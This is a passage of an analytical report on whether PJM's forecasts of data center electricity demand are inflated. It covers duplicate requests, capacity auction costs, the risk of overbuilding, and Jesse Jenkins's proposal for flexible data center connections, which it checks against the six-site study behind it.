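The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's residential customers, challenged these additions in an October 2025 letter to PJM. It noted that PJM's utilities expected about as much data center growth in their region over five years as independent forecasters expected nationwide. The office also found the additions far out of proportion to the investment they would require. It complained that outsiders could not see what thresholds the utilities used to decide which projects to count.

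This is a good test because it doesn't depend on judging any single project. PJM serves 67 million people, about a fifth of the country. Its share of new data centers could well be more than a fifth because it includes northern Virginia, but it can't be all of them, since Texas and other states are adding data centers too. The test does rely on the national forecasts, which forecasters have since raised a good deal. Higher national forecasts would shrink the discrepancy but might not remove it.

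Joe Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, shared the concern. He told Fortune (2025) that nobody had looked carefully enough at the forecast to know what was speculative, double-counted or real. His complaint doesn't establish how large the error is.

London Economics International (2025) concluded that data center projections are biased upward. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, paid for the report, so the conclusion deserves somewhat less weight than a neutral study's.

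PJM published a lower demand forecast on January 14, 2026, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the grid in an age of uncertain demand growth*. E&E News' *PJM to ratchet down projected AI power demand for eastern US* had reported beforehand that PJM would cut its estimate for large users. This reduction is stronger evidence than any count of requests because PJM had already discounted requests in its forecast. However, PJM still expected demand to grow, and one downward revision after several upward ones doesn't show that the new figure is right.

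### Rules that filter requests

Utilities and regulators have begun to make requests more expensive and more binding. State regulators approved 29 special tariffs for large customers in 2025, according to Quinlan. Their terms work in different ways:

- **Deposits and study fees** make each application cost something. They should discourage developers without funding, but a rich company racing to open a site worth billions of dollars may happily pay several deposits.
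- **Disclosure of duplicates** requires a developer to reveal whether it has requested power for the same project elsewhere. Planners can then count the project once, provided that the utilities involved compare their lists.
- **Minimum payments** oblige the customer to pay for much of the power it reserved even if it uses less. Contracts often last 10 to 15 years, with a fee for leaving early. Few companies would sign two such contracts for one campus, and a company that expects to use 560 MW has a reason not to reserve 800 MW.

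Minimum payments are probably the most useful of the three for forecasting, because they also discourage customers from overstating the size of real projects. But they take effect only when the customer signs, and until then a duplicate request can remain in several queues.

In November 2025, PJM pressed its utilities to throw out projects that hide duplicates, according to the Financial Times' *'Phantom' data centres muddy forecasts for US power needs*. Duke Energy's finance chief, Brian Savoy, told the newspaper that the industry had to prevent "double, triple and quadruple counting". Under tougher rules, AEP Ohio has already cut about 30 percent of its pipeline and the California utility PG&E has removed 400 MW, according to Energy Central's summary of the article.

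These cuts are good evidence that many requests were weak, but weaker evidence about forecasts. AEP Ohio's forecast includes only customers who have signed contracts, so the utility could lose a large part of its pipeline without changing its forecast. Some of the projects that left may also have been real and gone to a utility with easier terms, in which case they still belong in the national total. Moving is getting harder, because utilities serving eight of the ten largest data center hotspots have been overhauling their pricing too.

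## Does Jenkins fear building too much or too little?

Jenkins talks mostly about the risk of building too little. In July 2025 he argued that PJM could not connect power plants fast enough to keep up with demand, and in March 2026 he said the grid's institutions weren't designed for growth on this scale. He also wants to avoid unnecessary construction, but in those two conversations he worried more about equipment that sits idle most of the year than about data centers that never open.

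### How a forecast becomes a bill

Jenkins explained PJM's capacity auction to Heatmap News listeners just after the July 2025 results came out. PJM forecasts the peak demand in each part of its region and adds a reserve margin, usually about 15 percent in summer, in case plants fail or the weather is extreme. It then holds an auction for that much supply. Each winning plant gets a fixed payment for being available for a year, on top of what it earns from selling electricity. It pays a large penalty if it doesn't run when PJM needs it.

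If the forecast is higher, PJM buys more capacity, which can raise the price of the rest. At the latest price of $325 per megawatt-day, an extra 1,000 MW costs about $119 million a year. If buying it raises the price by $10 per megawatt-day, the other 138,000 MW cost about $500 million more a year.

The July 2025 auction cleared at $329 per megawatt-day, or about $120,000 a year for each megawatt. The price had been $28.92 for the year starting in June 2024 and $269.92 for the year after, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

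High prices should attract new plants, and PJM designed its auctions to take place three years before the supply is needed so that developers would have time to build. But Jenkins said that connecting a plant to the grid can take three to five years, so developers can't respond in time however high the price goes. The July 2025 auction took place less than a year ahead, for supply starting in June 2026.

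For this reason Jenkins praised Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, whose legal action had led PJM to cap the price. Jenkins said that customers would have paid $8.3 billion more if the price had reached the old limit of $500. The market monitor's estimates imply a much smaller saving of $3.2 billion for the July auction. According to Utility Dive, the monitor estimated that the cap saved $13.1 billion over two auctions, $9.9 billion of it in December 2025.

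Jenkins expected the July result to raise average retail bills by 20 to 30 percent over one to three years. How quickly bills rise depends on how each utility buys power. Most New Jersey households, for example, have a plan that replaces a third of its supply contracts each year. PJM (2025) expected only "modest" increases in wholesale costs in most areas, but it compared the result with the previous year, when capacity prices had already jumped, while Jenkins compared it with 2024.

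His estimate still looks somewhat high for PJM as a whole. He said capacity cost about $4 per megawatt-hour in 2024 and would now cost around $40. According to Utility Dive, capacity costs rose by 262 percent in 2025, which would bring them to about $13. The auction price averaged about $170 that year, so a price of $329 should mean a cost of roughly $26 per megawatt-hour. For a household paying 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill would rise by about 21 percent if capacity costs rose to $40, and by about 13 percent if they rose to $26.

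Some households pay more than the average because they use a larger share of their electricity at peak times. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026) note in *AI for AI* that residential bills had already risen by 20 percent in parts of New Jersey, so Jenkins's range is plausible for the places most affected by the price increases.

### Is the shortage in the supply or in the forecast?

The next two auctions supported Jenkins's view that high prices weren't bringing in enough supply. In December 2025, for the first time across its whole region, PJM fell short of the supply it needs to meet its reliability standard, which allows one shortage in ten years. In July 2026 the price again hit the cap, now $325, and the auction cost $16.4 billion, according to PJM (2026). PJM still fell 6,831 MW short, and new plants and upgrades to old ones contributed only 525 MW.

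These shortfalls don't make blackouts certain. PJM still expects a reserve margin of 14.7 percent. It planned a special purchase of extra supply for September 2026 and has begun matching large customers with developers who can sell them power for ten years or more.

The market monitor puts more of the blame on demand. It says the market is tight almost entirely because of data centers, both actual and forecast, and that the "extreme uncertainty" of the forecasts is unprecedented, according to Utility Dive. Bowring, its head, attributed $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the July 2026 auction's cost to data centers, BTW Media reported. He put their share of the cost of the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46 percent.

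For the December 2025 auction, the monitor separated existing and committed data centers from those that appear only in forecasts. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), the forecasts raised prices by 61 percent, and the existing and committed data centers raised them by only 4 percent. In its headline, the association, whose members pay these prices, blames the forecasts for $47 billion. But $47 billion is roughly the cost of all the capacity PJM bought in three auctions, so the forecasts can't account for all of it.

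The monitor's figures measure how much customers are paying because of forecasts, but not how much of the forecast is wrong. Many of the unbuilt data centers will probably open. But the July 2026 shortfall equals the demand of only about seven gigawatt-scale campuses, so if that many in the forecast fail to open by 2028, PJM will have enough supply.

Jenkins and Bowring could both be right, because bad forecasts can also discourage new supply. Investigators for the State of New Jersey found that developers are reluctant to build partly because they don't know how many data centers will come, and partly because PJM may change its market rules. Crosier and colleagues add that a new plant lowers the price its owner earns on its other plants. In their model, an investor can therefore profit by stopping building while demand is still growing. Customers might end up paying for forecast demand even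 if it never appears, and still face a shortage if it does.

### The risk of overbuilding

A forecast that is too high costs customers money for a year if it is used in one capacity auction, but they may pay for decades if it leads a utility to build a power plant or transmission line.

Jenkins discussed this risk in general terms in July 2025. He said roughly half of a retail bill pays for fixed costs, such as power lines and rarely used plants. New demand can lower everyone's rates by spreading those costs over more electricity, but only if utilities don't add fixed costs as fast as demand grows.

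Suppose a utility has $10 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 100 TWh, so these costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It expects demand to grow by 20 percent and expands to match, which raises its fixed costs to $12 billion a year. If demand grows by only 10 percent, fixed costs rise to 10.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. They would have fallen to 9.1 cents if the utility had served the same growth with its existing system.

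Jenkins's own example was electric cars, which can force utilities to build more if everyone charges at the busiest hour. In the March 2026 interview, he spoke mainly about the difficulty of meeting demand, while the other two speakers, Atkinson and Roberts, warned about canceled data centers. Atkinson said that utilities will probably build some generation for sites that never open, and that this could lock in gas power. Roberts feared that the gas turbines would become stranded assets, investments that stop paying for themselves, and that their owners would want to keep running them.

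The Maryland Office of People's Counsel warned PJM that if data center companies suffer large losses, the cost of unneeded power plants and lines could fall on customers who can't take their business elsewhere.

The best-known precedent is the Washington Public Power Supply System, which built power plants for public utilities in the Pacific Northwest. Stephen Bessasparis recounts in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that demand there had grown by 7 percent a year for two decades, doubling every ten years. Forecasters expected serious shortages by the 1980s, so the system began building five nuclear reactors. Growth slowed in the 1970s, as it did elsewhere, and the system finished only one reactor. In July 1983 it announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion in bonds. Some customers in the region still pay for the unfinished reactors in their monthly bills.

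Utilities have better ways to protect themselves now. The Northwest's planners were predicting how much electricity a whole region's customers would use. A data center belongs to one company, and a utility can ask that company to sign a contract before construction starts. But if the company cancels its project, the utility can lose as much expected demand as a city would use.

Forecasts that are too low can also do serious harm. In August 2020, heat waves pushed California's demand above what planners expected, and nearly half a million people lost power over two days.

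Dong, Talkington and Xie (2026), in *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty*, compared the errors of building too many power lines and building too few. They modeled a simplified mid-Atlantic grid with seven proposed data centers of 3 GW each. In one example, five of the projects have an 80 percent chance of opening and two have a 10 percent chance.

| Plan | Yearly cost of new lines | Unmet demand if all seven open |
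|---|---|---|
| Build for all seven | $43.6 million | None |
| Build only for the likely five | $3.3 million | 132,570 MWh |
| Weigh every combination by its probability | $18.5 million | 12,956 MWh |

Across several hundred sets of probabilities, the weighted plan had the lowest total cost on average, even when the planners' probabilities were wrong. Building for every project came next. Ignoring the unlikely projects was far more expensive because Dong and colleagues assume that each megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs $10,000. At that rate, the shortage in the second row would cost $1.3 billion.

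The result supports Jenkins's emphasis on shortage, at least for power lines. But the planners in this model can't delay a data center's connection or ask it to draw less power, and either option would make underbuilding much cheaper. The model also assumes that each project succeeds or fails independently, but a fall in AI spending would probably cancel many at once.

### Jenkins's remedy

Jenkins wants data centers to connect sooner in exchange for drawing less when the grid is full. The arrangement he and Atkinson described would work like this:

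1. The utility simulates every hour of the year to see how much power its existing lines can always deliver to the site. The data center gets that amount as guaranteed, or firm, service.
2. The utility connects the data center at full size without waiting for new lines. It can tell the data center to give up the part above the firm amount when the lines are full.
3. In those hours, the data center uses batteries or its own generators, or postpones less urgent computing.
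4. The data center pays for new power supply, through a special tariff, a retailer or its own contracts with suppliers.

Jenkins told Roberts that data centers should pay for "all of the new energy and capacity that they need". He would prefer that supply to be clean. Otherwise, he said, data centers would mostly cause old coal and gas plants to run more often.

According to the American Public Power Association, the market monitor similarly recommends that new data centers bring their own generation, and says this would limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain forecasts on other customers. If a data center adds as much supply to the capacity market as it adds demand, the price for everyone else should stay about the same.

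### The six-site study

The main evidence for the remedy comes from *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), a study of 500 MW data centers by Camus, encoord and Jenkins's lab. The researchers tested six sites, one at a time, all in one PJM utility's territory. Jenkins told Roberts that two sites had no constraints and that "three" others had 7, 11, 13 and 35 hours of curtailment. He listed four figures, and the paper has four constrained sites, all given animal names to hide their locations.

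| Site | Firm service | Hours of curtailment a year | Largest cut | Longest event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 MW | 7 | 109 MW | 4 hours |
| Whale | 322 MW | 11 | 113 MW | 4 hours |
| Pony | 314 MW | 13 | 121 MW | 5 hours |
| Hare | 154 MW | 35 | 281 MW | 16 hours |
| Shark and Snake | 500 MW | 0 | None | None |

Hare's 35 hours include only hours when power lines are full. Brancucci and colleagues estimate that all six sites would also have to cut back for about 32 hours a year when PJM is short of generation. That brings Hare's total to about 67 hours, or 0.8 percent of the year. Jenkins's claim that data centers need to be flexible less than 1 percent of the time still holds, but the total is nearly twice the figure he gave.

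This may not hold where many data centers share the same lines. When Brancucci and colleagues connected all six sites at once, at 700 MW each, curtailment from full lines alone ranged from 4 to 166 hours. The worst site would have to cut back in 1.9 percent of hours. They call for more research on this and warn that other sites could need more curtailment than the six they chose.

The paper's best-known result, that flexible data centers could connect three to five years sooner, depends heavily on its assumptions about construction times. Brancucci and colleagues assume that a data center takes two years to build and that major grid upgrades or new power plants take five to seven, and the time saved is the difference.

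Clean supply is also hard to find quickly. In this study, PJM counts only about 6 percent of a solar farm's capacity toward meeting peak demand. A 500 MW data center could get about 158 MW of countable capacity from off-site sources within two years, most of it from 2,000 MW of solar panels. This was enough for Hare, which has little firm service to cover, but Koala would also need about 200 MW of gas generators on site, so the remedy could itself lock in some gas.

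Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. Camus and encoord sell software for planning flexible connections, and the study lists both as examples of the technology, along with Firma Power and Emerald AI, in which Jenkins has a stake. The results may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check them because the utility is anonymous.

The general idea has more independent support than these particular numbers. PJM's board has approved a framework that lets data centers connect faster if they bring new generation or accept early curtailment, according to Latitude Media's *The long-term grid impacts of data center flexibility*. The Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026) describes research in Nature Communications on combining flexible power use with better site choices.

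### Does the remedy work if the forecast is wrong?

It works well for power lines. If a utility connects a data center without upgrading the grid and the data center closes, other customers don't have to pay for a new line. If the data center opens but uses less power than it requested, the utility may never need the upgrade. But this protection may be temporary. Jenkins described flexibility as a replacement for upgrades, while the paper mostly treats it as a way for data centers to operate until the utility finishes the upgrades.

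Flexibility does much less to prevent unneeded power plants. In the study's model, PJM adds 2.17 GW of plants and batteries for each gigawatt of new data center demand. Making a fifth of that demand flexible reduces the total by 0.27 GW, or about an eighth. If PJM's forecast were 10 GW too high, the model would still add about 19 GW of unneeded capacity, even with that flexibility.

Making data centers secure their own supply helps more, because developers then build for customers with signed contracts rather than for a forecast. But data centers may not do this voluntarily. In the study's model, the price needed to attract enough new capacity is $1,116 per megawatt-day, more than three times PJM's current cap of $325. A company that can buy capacity at the capped price has little reason to pay for new plants unless regulators require it or offer a faster connection.

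Data centers gain a lot from connecting sooner while AI is profitable. Brancucci and colleagues estimate that connecting three years sooner would earn a 500 MW site about $1.5 billion after the extra costs, if each megawatt brings in $8 million a year. At $4 million, the gain falls to $0.1 billion. The incentive to accept Jenkins's terms would almost disappear if AI revenue were low, which is also when demand forecasts would be most likely to be too high.

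If a utility builds a power plant for a data center that closes early, the utility's other customers may have to pay for the plant. If a private developer builds it under a contract with the data center, the developer and its lenders take most of the loss, and other customers may benefit from the extra supply.

For example, a 1 GW gas plant costs about $2.4 billion at the price Brancucci and colleagues use. Suppose a utility recovers that cost evenly over 30 years, ignoring interest, and the data center signs a 15-year contract. Even if the data center makes every payment, $1.2 billion remains unrecovered when the contract ends. If it goes bankrupt after five years and leaves no deposit, $2 billion remains. Other customers would have to cover that amount unless the utility found a new buyer for the power.

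A longer contract or a large deposit would reduce this risk. Jenkins already expects similar guarantees from the companies that supply Firma Power, and he told Roberts that he trusts their promises of capacity if the contract requires them to pay damages for failing to deliver. He did not say in that interview what a data center should owe if it leaves early, and Brancucci and colleagues do not model an early closure.
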